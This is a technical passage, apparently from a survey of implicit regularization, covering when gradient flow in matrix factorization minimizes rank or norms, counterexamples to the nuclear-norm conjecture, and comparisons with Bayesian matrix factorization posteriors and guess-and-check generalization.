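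### When the greedy path misses the lowest rank

On random low-rank matrices, raising the rank only when necessary often produces a solution of the lowest possible rank. It can't do so efficiently in every case unless P = NP, because finding the lowest-rank matrix that matches given entries is NP-hard (Wang and Jacot, 2023, *Implicit bias of SGD in L_2-regularized linear DNNs*). Greedy Low-Rank Learning can miss the lowest rank when gradient descent at rank r settles at a local minimum that doesn't fit the data, although some other matrix of rank r does. The algorithm then adds a column and never searches again at the lower rank.

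Gradient flow can also end at a higher rank than necessary when the third assumption fails. Suppose we observe only the diagonal entries of a d × d matrix, all of them positive and distinct. The rank-one matrix vvᵀ fits them if the entries of v are their square roots. But the gradient ∇f(W) is a diagonal matrix, so gradient flow rescales each row of U without changing its direction. If U starts as a multiple of the identity, its rows stay perpendicular, and W ends as a diagonal matrix of rank d. A random start, however small, also gives rank d with probability 1.

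Greedy Low-Rank Learning ends at the same diagonal matrix. For d = 2 and diagonal entries 4 and 1, it first fits the 4 and reaches the matrix with diagonal (4, 0). Tilting the single column slightly would start to fit the 1 as well, so this matrix isn't a local minimum at rank one. But adding a new column lowers the loss just as fast, and the algorithm adds one without first tilting the existing one. The example is extreme, since the diagonal gives little information about the other entries, but it shows that even an initialization approaching zero doesn't guarantee the lowest rank.

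Noise can lower the rank afterwards if the loss also includes a penalty on the squared weights. With this penalty and a depth of at least 3, the loss can have local minima of several ranks, and gradient descent may get stuck at one whose rank is too high. Wang and Jacot proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using one randomly chosen entry per step, eventually jumps to lower rank and can't jump back if the penalty and step size are small enough. A jump can happen when many consecutive steps draw entries from the same few columns while the penalty shrinks the other columns towards zero.

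The wait for a jump can be very long. In one experiment, all five networks of depth 4 jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five of depth 3 did. The one-way jumps also contradict a common approximation of SGD as gradient descent with Gaussian noise, which allows jumps in both directions and makes minima with lower loss more likely. In matrix factorization, where SGD ends up depends on the rank of the minima, so a distribution that weights them by loss would give the wrong prediction.

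## Cases in which no norm predicts the outcome

Greedy Low-Rank Learning predicts the endpoint of a matrix factorization by following the path of training. Theorists had first looked for a static description of the endpoint, and the leading candidate was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) studies matrix sensing in which a symmetric matrix holds the weights of each measurement. It writes the unknown matrix as W = UUᵀ with a square U, and starts gradient flow with W equal to α times a fixed full-rank matrix. The paper conjectures that if the endpoint converges as α shrinks to zero, and the limit fits the measurements, then the limit has the minimum nuclear norm among all fitting matrices without negative eigenvalues.

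Gunasekar and colleagues tested the conjecture on up to 150,000 small problems, which combined 15 ways of observing four entries of a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix with ten possible values for each entry. From small starting values, most endpoints had nearly the minimum nuclear norm, and the largest deviations were small enough to be numerical error. On a table of about 100,000 film ratings, gradient descent on the factors ended with a nuclear norm of 8,876, compared with a minimum of 8,391 and 20,912 for gradient descent on the entries themselves. Some other experiments also left a visible gap, which they thought could come from the finite size of the starting values or from numerical error, but might also point to a weakness in the conjecture.

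The conjecture has been proved for the case where W starts at αI, a multiple of the identity, and the measurement matrices commute (AB = BA for every pair). Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors, and W keeps these eigenvectors throughout training while its eigenvalues grow or shrink exponentially. For the single measurement 2W₁₁ + W₂₂ = 2, W₁₁ = αe^(2s) and W₂₂ = αe^s, where s grows during training. The smaller α is, the larger W₁₁ is relative to W₂₂ when W fits the measurement. As α approaches 0, the result approaches W₁₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, which is also the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

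If the measurement matrices don't commute, the order in which training applies them matters. Small steps along A, B, −A and −B, repeated many times, add up to a step along AB − BA, which may be a direction that no measurement supplies. If the errors varied erratically enough, even two measurements could move W almost anywhere. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the errors in real training to vary too smoothly for this to matter.

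Arora and colleagues conjectured the contrary, that no single norm or quasi-norm describes every case. They first extended the result for commuting measurements to factorizations of any depth. This rules out the natural idea that deeper factorizations minimize Schatten quasi-norms, which apply an ℓp quasi-norm with p below 1 to the singular values. In one of their examples, training ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0. Adding ε to the entries W₁₂ and W₂₁ doesn't affect the measurements, but it changes the two nonzero singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The nuclear norm stays at 2, but with ε = 0.5 the quasi-norm for p = 1/2 falls from 4 to 3.73, so training didn't minimize that quasi-norm.

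Depth thus doesn't change which norm describes the commuting case, but it did affect the results in matrix completion. When Arora and colleagues observed only a few entries, factorizations ended with a higher nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank, and both effects were stronger at depth 3 than depth 2. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. It equals 2 for a matrix with two equal singular values and is close to 1 when one is much larger than the rest. With many observed entries, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm also had the lowest rank, so those experiments couldn't distinguish a bias toward low nuclear norm from a bias toward low rank.

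### A missing entry that grows without limit

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proved the contrary conjecture with a 2 × 2 matrix completion problem. The observed entries are W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and only W₁₁ is missing. Every exact solution has determinant W₁₁ · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1, so its rank is 2 and its singular values multiply to 1. As |W₁₁| grows, the larger singular value grows and the smaller one, which is the distance to the nearest rank-one matrix, shrinks towards zero.

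| Missing entry W₁₁ | Nuclear norm | Smaller singular value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.62 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 0.099 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 0.010 | 1.001 |

When the other entries are fixed, every norm and quasi-norm of the matrix grows with the magnitude of the missing entry, W₁₁. This follows from the triangle inequality, or from its weaker form for quasi-norms. A low effective rank requires a large W₁₁, so it is incompatible with a small norm or quasi-norm.

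With two or more balanced factors, the determinant keeps its initial sign throughout training, because a shrinking singular value slows down at least in proportion to its size and so can't reach zero in finite time. If the determinant starts positive, W₁₁W₂₂ stays larger than W₁₂W₂₁. As training fits the observed entries, W₁₂W₂₁ approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0, so the missing entry, W₁₁, has to grow without limit. When W₂₂ has fallen to 0.01, for example, W₁₁ exceeds about 100.

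Razin and Cohen turned this into bounds that hold throughout training. Let ℓ be half the sum of squared errors on the observed entries. If the determinant starts positive, then:

- any norm or quasi-norm of W is at least a/√ℓ − b, where a and b are constants that depend on the norm;
- the effective rank is at most about 1 + 10√ℓ;
- the distance to the nearest matrix of rank at most one is at most 3√2 · √ℓ.

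For the nuclear norm, a is 1/√2 and b is 8. When the loss has fallen to one millionth, the nuclear norm is at least 699 and the effective rank is at most 1.01.

If the entries of the initial matrix are independent and symmetrically distributed around zero, its determinant is positive with probability one half, because flipping the sign of one row gives an equally likely matrix whose determinant has the opposite sign. Starting closer to zero doesn't change this probability, since multiplying a matrix by a positive number leaves the sign of its determinant unchanged. Razin and Cohen also proved that the loss goes to zero for two factors whose product starts at a small multiple of the identity, so every norm diverges in that case. For other starts and depths, their evidence that the loss approaches zero is experimental.

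The missing entry diverges slowly. With two factors initialized at the identity, once their product is close to rank one, gradient flow gives W₁₁ ≈ (6t)^(1/3) at time t, so the missing entry grows tenfold when t grows a thousandfold. A run of practical length therefore ends with a large but finite entry. In Razin and Cohen's experiments, the entry grew as the loss fell, and the effect was clearly stronger with three or more factors than with two.

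The exact zero among the observations isn't essential. Suppose the observed entries are W₁₂ = z, W₂₁ = z′ and W₂₂ = ε, and the determinant starts with the same sign as zz′. The lower bound on a norm then becomes

a′|zz′|/(|ε| + √(2ℓ)) − b′,

which stays finite as the loss vanishes, unless ε is zero. With z = z′ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a matrix that starts with a positive determinant and ends up fitting the data has a missing entry of at least 100. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm has a missing entry of 0.01 and a norm of 2. Making ε smaller widens this gap as much as we like.

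Razin and Cohen concluded that low rank describes the implicit bias better than any norm does, but their example doesn't fully separate the two explanations. With ε = 0.01, training from a positive determinant can approach only solutions with a non-negative determinant. Among these, the solution whose missing entry is 100 has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm. The norm might therefore fail to predict the outcome only because training can't reach solutions with a negative determinant, not because training favours low rank. Razin and Cohen also acknowledge that they didn't formally refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which assumes that the endpoint converges to a finite matrix.

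### A problem that separates rank from the nuclear norm

Li and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a counterexample based on their account of greedy rank growth. Training ends if the first step of that process reaches a rank-one matrix that fits the data, however large the matrix's norm. They chose a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose observed entries are W₁₃ = 1, W₁₄ = W₂₃ = R for a large number R, and their mirror images across the diagonal.

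Choosing either 1 or R for each missing entry can give a rank-2 matrix with nuclear norm 4R, the smallest possible. The matrix vvᵀ with v = (1, R, 1, R) also fits and has rank 1, but its nuclear norm is 2R² + 2. For R = 100, the norms are 400 and 20,002, and the missing entry W₂₄ is 1 in the first matrix and 10,000 in the second. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization converges to the rank-1 matrix. No barrier can explain this result, because neither solution has a negative eigenvalue and the conjecture covers exactly such matrices.

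The two nuclear norms differ by 2(R − 1)². For R = 1.1 that is only 0.02, compared with a norm of 4.4, so a numerical search over problems with entries of similar size could easily miss a counterexample of this kind.

### A single ReLU neuron

Even when no norm predicts the outcome, some other function of the parameters might. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, ruled out all such functions for a single ReLU unit applied to w·x, one of the smallest nonlinear models. If the activation function is strictly increasing, gradient flow ends at the solution closest to its starting point, as in linear regression, but this result changes for ReLU because it is flat for negative inputs.

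Their example has the three inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For any γ ≥ 0, every weight vector (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits the data, and s = 0 gives the smallest norm. When training starts at zero, w₂ first rises. If γ is positive, this makes the neuron active on the third input, whose target is 0, so gradient descent lowers both w₂ and w₃. Once w₂ + w₃ falls below zero, the third input no longer affects training, so w₃ stops changing. The final s is 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

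Suppose training always ends at a solution that minimizes some fixed function R(w). Then R must have the same value at all four endpoints, because each of them is a solution for every γ. Rotating the inputs rotates the endpoint, and scaling the targets scales it, so R must also have equal values at many other pairs of points. Vardi and Shamir showed that these equalities force R to be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so R cannot be used to predict which solution training reaches.

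Minimizing the Euclidean norm nevertheless approximates the outcome well. Because ReLU is a nondecreasing function, the distance from the weights to any exact solution never increases during gradient flow. If training starts at zero, the weights therefore end no farther from the minimum-norm solution than zero is, so their norm is at most twice the minimum. In the example with γ = 5, it exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1%. Bounds on test error that rely on a small norm still apply, with a slightly worse constant.

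Vardi and Shamir found much the same for a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and a trained output weight. For this network, a function of the parameters can express only that the two layers have equal norms, which gradient flow from a small initialization guarantees anyway. This extension depends on an assumption about where gradient flow ends, which they supported with experiments but didn't prove.

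### Convex problems built to defeat a penalty

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) studies convex losses for which stochastic gradient descent provably performs well on new examples but an arbitrary minimizer of the training loss may not. Something besides the fit to the training data must therefore explain the good performance, and a hidden penalty would be a natural candidate.

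Gradient descent on a smooth convex function with a flat region of minimizers doesn't always end at the minimizer closest to its start. A construction that shows this also rules out every reasonable penalty that stays the same for all distributions of examples. A reasonable penalty must not be constant away from zero, and if it is high at some point, it must be high at nearby points too. The second condition excludes functions that penalize only scattered points that training never reaches.

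The penalty could also depend on the distribution, though not on the particular sample. Dauber and colleagues ruled out strongly convex penalties, such as the squared Euclidean norm, when the number of parameters is similar to the number of examples. For other penalties, they constructed a distribution in which a very large set of solutions have the same training loss and penalty, and stochastic gradient descent picks among them arbitrarily. The set is so large that fitting the training data well with a solution from it does not guarantee good performance on new examples. A penalty can therefore describe a real bias of the algorithm without explaining why the algorithm generalizes.

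Nobody trains models on these loss functions, so they provide little evidence about how often a penalty fails in practice. Razin and Cohen see them as support for the common view that implicit bias comes from the optimizer and model together, not from the optimizer alone.

### When gradient flow does minimize a potential

Many models do have a function that gradient flow minimizes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give a general account of them. Suppose the weights w of a linear model are a function w = G(x) of the trained parameters x, and J is the matrix of derivatives of G. Gradient flow on x then moves the weights according to

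dw/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(w).

A mirror flow instead follows d∇R(w)/dt = −∇L(w), where R is a strictly convex function called the potential. The two flows agree if JJᵀ equals the inverse of R's Hessian along the whole path. In linear regression, ∇L(w) is always a linear combination of the training inputs, so ∇R(w) − ∇R(w₀) is too, where w₀ is the starting point. This is the optimality condition for minimizing R(w) − ∇R(w₀)·w over all solutions, so the flow ends at that minimum if it reaches zero loss.

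When each weight is a square, w = u², the potential is a multiple of the sum of w(log w − 1) over the weights. For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 with both weights starting at 0.0001, the optimality condition requires log(w₂/0.0001) to be twice log(w₁/0.0001). The only positive solution that satisfies this is the known endpoint, (0.016, 2.492). The potential gives the exact endpoint for a start of any size, while the ℓ1 norm gives only the limit as the starting weights approach zero.

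Vardi describes a related result, by Woodworth and colleagues, for weights of the form w = u² − v² with every u and v starting at α. Although w starts at zero for every α, the function that training minimizes changes from the ℓ1 norm for small α to the ℓ2 norm for large α. On the same equation, training ends at (1.00, 2.00) for α = 10, (0.92, 2.04) for α = 1 and (0.016, 2.492) for α = 0.01. The model and the data alone therefore don't determine which solution training reaches.

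Li, Wang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a potential exists if the parametrization commutes, meaning that moving x along the gradient of one weight and then another leads to the same place in either order. They also showed that a slightly weaker condition is necessary. The potential depends on the parametrization and the starting point but not on the loss. Conversely, every mirror flow is the gradient flow of some commuting parametrization. No potential can exist if training can reach two settings of x that give the same w but different JJᵀ, because the next movement of w then depends on more than w.

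The nuclear-norm result for commuting measurements holds for the same reason. Each measurement matrix A moves the factor U in the direction AU, and the order of two such movements does not matter if their matrices commute. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that finite steps or momentum would take W off the curved surface that their proof relies on. In ordinary linear regression the corresponding surface is flat, so neither would take the weights off it.

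A mirror flow on a nonlinear model doesn't necessarily minimize its potential. The single ReLU neuron follows ordinary gradient flow, which is a mirror flow with half the squared Euclidean norm as its potential, but the final weights don't minimize that norm. In Vardi and Shamir's example, the third input contributes to the gradient early in training and then stops, but its early effect remains in the final weights.

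### Four claims of different strength

It is easy to read these impossibility results as saying more than they do. At least four claims need separate answers:

- No norm or quasi-norm is always minimal at the endpoint. Razin and Cohen proved this for matrix factorization, with one problem that rules out all of them at once.
- No data-independent penalty works, meaning one function that applies to every dataset. This is true of a single ReLU neuron started at zero and of the convex problems that Dauber and colleagues constructed. For matrix factorization, Vardi notes only that nobody knows an explicit function.
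- No function of the parameters works, even one that may depend on the data. Taken literally, this is false. Vardi and Shamir point out that we can always define a function that is 0 at the endpoint of training and 1 everywhere else. Such a function is useless as an explanation, so the open question is whether a simple one exists.
- No description of the endpoint is possible at all. None of these results supports this claim.

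When no norm predicts the outcome, it can sometimes be described in other ways. Greedy Low-Rank Learning gives the endpoint in Li and colleagues' counterexample. For the ReLU neuron, *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (Lee, Sim and Ye, 2022) describes the implicit bias in terms of support vectors, which depend on the training data. A norm can also predict the outcome if the data are restricted. Vardi cites a proof that, if the training inputs are orthogonal and the initialization meets certain conditions, two-layer ReLU networks converge to the solution whose parameters have the smallest Euclidean norm.

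### Whether rank can replace the norm

Razin and Cohen proposed that training minimizes rank, and looked for the same tendency in tensor factorizations. A tensor is an array with any number of indices, and its rank is the smallest number of products of vectors that add up to it. These factorizations correspond to a type of nonlinear network that multiplies its hidden values together. When the true tensor had rank one, gradient descent from a small initialization tended to find solutions of low rank, and it estimated the missing entries far more accurately than filling them with zeros would have.

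Rank, as a static description, also fails to predict some outcomes. In Razin and Cohen's 2 × 2 example every exact solution has rank 2, so rank can't distinguish them, and we need a continuous measure such as the effective rank. In other cases minimizing rank predicts the wrong solution. For example, training on only the diagonal entries of W = UUᵀ ends at full rank instead of rank one. The nuclear norm can't distinguish these solutions either, because for matrices without negative eigenvalues it equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the same for every solution. In Arora and colleagues' example with diagonal entries 1, 1, 0 and so on, setting ε = 1 gives a solution of rank one, but training ends at rank 2.

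The pattern of observed entries explains part of this. Under gradient flow on UUᵀ, row i of U changes only by adding multiples of the rows j for which entry (i, j) is observed. If the indices fall into groups with no observed entry between them, each group trains independently. Suppose there are two such groups and each ends with a rank-one block. After a random start, their rows of U will almost always point in different directions, so the whole matrix has rank 2 even though a rank-one matrix fits all the data. In the diagonal problem, every index is its own group. In Li and colleagues' counterexample, the observed entries connect all four indices in a chain, and training reaches a rank-one solution.

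The evidence for a low-rank bias in nonlinear networks is mixed. Vardi cites work in which gradient flow with the squared loss showed no bias towards low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks on small datasets. The same work found some tendency towards low rank in deep networks trained with the logistic loss, or with the squared loss and an explicit penalty on the weights. Even where training does end at low-rank matrices, the low rank may itself need an explanation. One possible explanation is that matrices close to low rank fill most of the volume in the network's own geometry.

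## Bayesian matrix factorization compared with gradient flow

The nuclear norm doesn't always predict where gradient flow ends in a matrix factorization, but it does identify the most probable setting of a Bayesian one. Bayesian matrix factorization places a prior on the factors, not on the matrix they produce. In the simplest version, every entry of W₁ and W₂ has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance c², and the data are entries of W = W₂W₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior density is

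(squared error)/(2σ²) + (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)/(2c²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. For two numbers, w₁² + w₂² is at least 2|w₁w₂|, with equality when they have the same size. Similarly, the smallest value of ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² among all factors with product W is twice the nuclear norm of W. The most probable setting therefore minimizes the squared error plus 2σ²/c² times the nuclear norm. As the noise vanishes, its product matrix becomes the exact solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues thus amounts to saying that gradient flow from a tiny start finds the peak of this posterior.

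*Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization* (Nakajima and Sugiyama, 2011) shows that if every entry is observed, the posterior peak has the same singular vectors as the data. Its singular values are those of the data minus σ²/c², with negative results set to zero. For example, if σ²/c² is 1, singular values of 5 and 0.5 become 4 and 0.

### What averaging adds

As c grows, the prior on the factors flattens and the nuclear-norm penalty disappears. The posterior average of the product still shrinks the data towards zero, because a flat prior on the factors isn't flat on their product. For example, the product of two independent standard Gaussian numbers is within 0.1 of zero about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a single standard Gaussian, although both have variance 1.

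The exact average is hard to compute for large matrices, so practitioners often use variational Bayes. This method replaces the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form, here one in which the two factors are independent. Nakajima and Sugiyama also assumed that the columns within each factor are independent. *Global Solution of Fully-Observed Variational Bayesian Matrix Factorization is Column-Wise Independent*, by Nakajima, Sugiyama and Babacan, proves that this extra assumption doesn't change the global solution when every entry of the matrix is observed.

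With nearly flat priors, the variational solution changes a singular value γ to γ − Mσ²/γ, where M is the larger dimension of the matrix and σ² is the noise variance, and prunes it to zero if γ² is below Mσ². For a 100 × 200 matrix with σ² = 0.1, a singular value of 10 becomes 8, one of 5 becomes 1, and anything below 4.47 becomes zero. Unlike the nuclear-norm penalty, this correction subtracts more from small singular values than from large ones. In *Perfect Dimensionality Recovery by Variational Bayesian PCA*, Nakajima, Tomioka and colleagues give a condition under which such pruning finds the correct number of components as the matrix becomes very large.

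Some of the pruning comes from the approximation. Nakajima and Sugiyama compared the estimates for a 1 × 1 matrix, where W = w₁w₂, with noise variance 1 and nearly flat priors:

| Observed value | Most probable setting | Exact posterior average | Variational average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.95 | 2.67 |

The exact posterior has two ridges, one with both factors positive and one with both negative. When the observed value is 1, the ridges are close together, and the variational method covers both with a single Gaussian centred at zero. When it is 2, the method fits the Gaussian to one ridge. Averaging over the exact posterior shrinks the value only slightly, and never to zero, while the prior is fixed. If the prior variances are also fitted to the data, even the exact average is 0.00 for an observed value of 1 and 1.25 for 2.

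All these formulas assume that no entry is missing, so they show how Bayesian methods remove noise from a matrix, but not how those methods fill in missing entries.

### Why the prior favours low rank, and when it stops

The prior's preference for small products is a special case of a preference for low rank. We can measure this preference by how quickly the prior probability of being within a distance ε of the true matrix falls as ε shrinks. For small ε, this probability is roughly proportional to ε^(2λ), apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more prior volume near the truth. Takio and Suzuki (2025) recall in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* that λ is d/2 in regular models, which have no redundancy among their d parameters. Singular models, which have redundant parameters, can have much smaller coefficients. *The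 Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020) describes how Watanabe derived the Bayesian prediction error of singular models on large datasets. To leading order, this error is λ divided by the number of examples.

Reduced-rank regression is the statistical name for a two-layer linear network with several outputs, and Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its exact learning coefficient in 2005. If both factors are n × n and the true matrix has rank r, the coefficient is (3n² + 2nr − r²)/8, plus 1/8 when 3n + r is odd. For n = 100, it is 3,987.5 at rank 10 and 5,000 at rank 100. The posterior can therefore favour low rank without gradient descent.

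This preference depends on the width (the number of columns of W₂ and rows of W₁). Once the width reaches 2n, the coefficient is n²/2 at every rank, the same as for a matrix whose entries are fitted directly. For small matrices, the preference is weak even at width n. With n = 2, the coefficient is 1.5 for the zero matrix and 2 for both rank one and rank two, so only a logarithmic factor favours rank one over rank two.

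### The posterior of the 2 × 2 completion problem

We can compare the posterior with gradient flow on the problem where W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1, W₂₂ = 0 and W₁₁ is missing. None of the cited papers derives this posterior, so we derive it here.

Flipping the signs of row 1 and column 2 of W changes the sign of W₁₁ but leaves the observed entries unchanged. W₁₂ flips twice and stays at 1, W₂₁ is in neither the row nor the column, and W₂₂ stays at 0. Flipping row 1 of the last factor and column 2 of the first produces the same change in W. A Gaussian prior gives the flipped factors the same density, and the squared error on the observed entries is also the same. Every setting of the factors therefore has an equally probable counterpart with the opposite value of W₁₁, so the posterior of W₁₁ is symmetric around 0 and has mean 0. This holds at any depth, with any tolerance for error, and for any prior under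 which the factors' entries are independent and symmetric around 0, as long as the mean exists.

For two 2 × 2 factors with standard Gaussian entries, we can also find the spread. Let c be row 2 of W₂ and d column 2 of W₁. Since W₂₂ = c·d = 0, these vectors are perpendicular. The condition W₁₂ = 1 fixes the component of W₂'s first row along d and leaves its component along c free. Similarly, W₂₁ = 1 fixes the component of W₁'s first column along c and leaves its component along d free. Multiplying the row by the column gives

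W₁₁ = s/‖c‖ + t/‖d‖,

where s and t are the two free components, which are independent standard Gaussians. Averaging over the lengths of c and d gives W₁₁ a standard deviation of about 1.7. Fewer than one posterior sample in 10,000 has |W₁₁| above 10, and the share above 100 is below 10^(−43).

For gradient flow with two or more balanced factors, Razin and Cohen's theorem implies that if the determinant starts positive, |W₁₁| goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero. Training therefore moves into a region where the posterior mass vanishes. Starting from the identity at depth 2, |W₁₁| reaches 10 at about t = 170 and 100 at about t = 170,000. Training would take longer to leave the bulk of the posterior under a wider prior, but it would eventually do so under any fixed prior.

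The posterior mean, the posterior peak and the solution with the smallest nuclear norm all have W₁₁ = 0, which gives the highest effective rank of any exact solution. Under gradient flow, the effective rank instead approaches 1. A typical posterior sample doesn't predict this either, since the effective rank is about 1.6 when |W₁₁| is one standard deviation from zero.

Averaging over many training runs would hide this difference. The sign flip also turns one gradient-flow path into another, and it leaves the determinant's sign unchanged because it multiplies the determinant by −1 twice. A random start and its sign-flipped copy are equally likely, so each run in which W₁₁ goes to plus infinity has an equally likely counterpart in which it goes to minus infinity. At any finite time, the distribution of W₁₁ over runs is therefore symmetric around 0, like the posterior, even though W₁₁ moves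 away from 0 in each run with a positive determinant.

### With more width, guess and check does no better than chance

This example has only one missing entry, and Razin and Cohen chose its data to separate rank from norms. Alexander and colleagues studied single posterior draws in a more standard setting, matrix sensing with a low-rank true matrix. They measured generalization by the squared error in directions perpendicular to all the training measurements. Fitting the data exactly gives no direct information about these directions.

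The first theorem concerns factorizations of fixed depth and growing width. The factors have independent entries drawn from a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform one, and scaled so that the product keeps a similar size as the width grows. The theorem covers linear models and also models that apply a nonlinear function between factors, such as tanh or sine, if the function is antisymmetric, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), and meets some mild regularity conditions. For any fixed thresholds on the training and generalization errors, the probability that a guess-and-check solution generalizes approaches the probability that a random draw from the prior does, so in the limit, fitting the training data doesn't improve the chance of generalizing. With a Gaussian prior, the difference between the two probabilities is at most of order 1/√k at width k.

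The reason is that a wide product looks like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Each entry of W = W₂W₁ is a sum of k products, so the entries become jointly Gaussian as k grows, by the central limit theorem. They are uncorrelated at every width, but at small widths they are still dependent because they share factors. If W₁₁ is large, the first row of W₂ is probably long, which makes a large W₁₂ more likely. For Gaussian factors scaled to give every entry variance 1, the covariance of W₁₁² and W₁₂² is exactly 2/k, which is 1 at width 2 and 0.01 at width 200. When the entries are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the matrix's components along perpendicular directions are also independent, so the measurements carry no information about the directions they don't measure.

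In this limit, the posterior average is zero in every unmeasured direction, so it equals the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, as in linear regression. In matrix completion, it fills every missing entry with 0. Averaging avoids the random errors of a single draw, but it doesn't bias the solution toward low rank, so it doesn't recover the low-rank matrix.

Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie for linear factorizations of depth 2, with measurements that nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices (the restricted isometry property). From a small Gaussian start, gradient descent with small steps reaches a low generalization error with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Combined with the theorem on guess and check, this proves that gradient descent generalizes better in this case. However, the start must have a variance at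 most of order k^(−27/2), whereas guess and check uses a prior of ordinary size. The advantage is therefore proved only for gradient descent with a tiny initialization, not for starts drawn from the prior itself.

The training threshold is fixed, so a sufficiently strict threshold at each width might still make guess and check generalize. Alexander and colleagues ruled this out for square matrices with two linear factors and a Gaussian prior, but only when the true matrix is zero. For nonzero true matrices, their theorem doesn't cover thresholds that shrink as the width grows.

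### With more depth, it can succeed

Depth has the opposite effect in their second theorem. It assumes linear factors of fixed width, measurements with the restricted isometry property, and a rank-one true matrix whose squared entries sum to 1. The prior is Gaussian, but after each draw the factors are rescaled so that the squared entries of their product also sum to 1. The generalization error of a guess-and-check solution is then below a constant times the training threshold with probability 1 − O(1/d), where d is the depth. As d grows and the threshold shrinks, guess and check recovers the true matrix almost exactly.

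In Bayesian matrix factorization, the low rank comes from the prior. When many random square matrices are multiplied, the ratio between the product's largest and second-largest singular values grows exponentially with depth, so after rescaling, nearly every draw from the prior is close to rank one. Under the restricted isometry property, two rank-one matrices that give nearly the same measurements must be close to each other, so any such draw that fits the data is near the true matrix. The probability of fitting the data also stays above a positive constant as the depth grows, so the rare draws that aren't close to rank one make up only a small share of the posterior.

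The depth this requires grows with the width. A standard formula for products of Gaussian matrices implies that each extra factor increases the ratio of the top two singular values by about 15% in the long run for 5 × 5 matrices and about 0.5% for 100 × 100 matrices.

The assumptions suit guess and check unusually well, because a very deep prior concentrates on matrices with the same rank and size as the true one. If the true matrix had rank two, the same prior would put less and less probability near it as the depth grew. The theorem therefore shows that prior volume can replace gradient descent when the prior matches the task, but not that deeper priors are better in general.

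### Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 random measurements, using linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU factorizations. Leaky ReLU shrinks only negative inputs, to a fifth of their size, so it isn't antisymmetric. For each problem, they drew 100 million settings from the prior in the width experiments and a billion in the depth experiments. They then averaged the generalization errors of all draws that fitted the data, so their results describe how well a typical draw performs, not how well the averaged matrix does.

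At depth 2, guess and check generalized worse as width increased, until it did no better than draws that ignored the data. Gradient descent generalized well at every width, though less well with Leaky ReLU. At width 5, guess and check improved as depth increased to 10, approaching the accuracy of gradient descent. The same patterns appeared with uniform priors, in matrix completion, and with true matrices of rank two. Depth also helped without the rescaling that the theorem assumes.

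In the rank-two experiments, gradient descent generalized less well at larger depths because it found solutions with a lower effective rank than the true matrix. These solutions could still fit the data because there were only 22 measurements for 25 entries. A strong preference for low rank can therefore hurt gradient descent too, when the true rank isn't the lowest that fits the data.

The matrices had to be tiny because guess and check takes so much computation, and with ordinary ReLU the method needed too many draws to run. The theorems have unspecified constants, so they can't be used to calculate how wide or deep a particular factorization must be. They also use different priors, since only the depth theorem rescales the product.

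### Deep linear networks with one output

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) gives the exact posterior for linear networks with a single output, at any depth and width. Such a network computes θ·x, where the vector θ is the product of all its weight matrices. The weights have Gaussian priors, and the posterior includes only exact fits to the data. Since θ has a single row, its rank is at most one, so depth can't help by lowering it.

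The prior on θ is the same in every direction, so, as in ordinary linear regression, every posterior sample is the minimum-norm solution θ* plus a random vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, and the posterior mean is θ*. This holds for every depth and width, and depth changes only the length of the random vector.

In a model with no hidden layers, this length doesn't depend on the training targets. In a deeper network, the components of θ share the same weights, so a large θ* is evidence that the rest of θ is large too. When the network's width is much larger than both its depth and the number of examples, the strength of this effect depends only on the effective depth, which is the number of hidden layers times the number of examples, divided by the width.

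Suppose there are 10,000 input dimensions and 100 examples, the prior gives θ a typical length of 1, and θ* also has length 1. The examples cover only 1% of the dimensions, so if the true vector has no preferred direction, its length is probably around 10. The formula of Hanin and Zlokapa gives the following approximate lengths for the random part of a sample:

| Effective depth | Length of the random part |
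|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 9.7 |
| Infinite | 9.9 |

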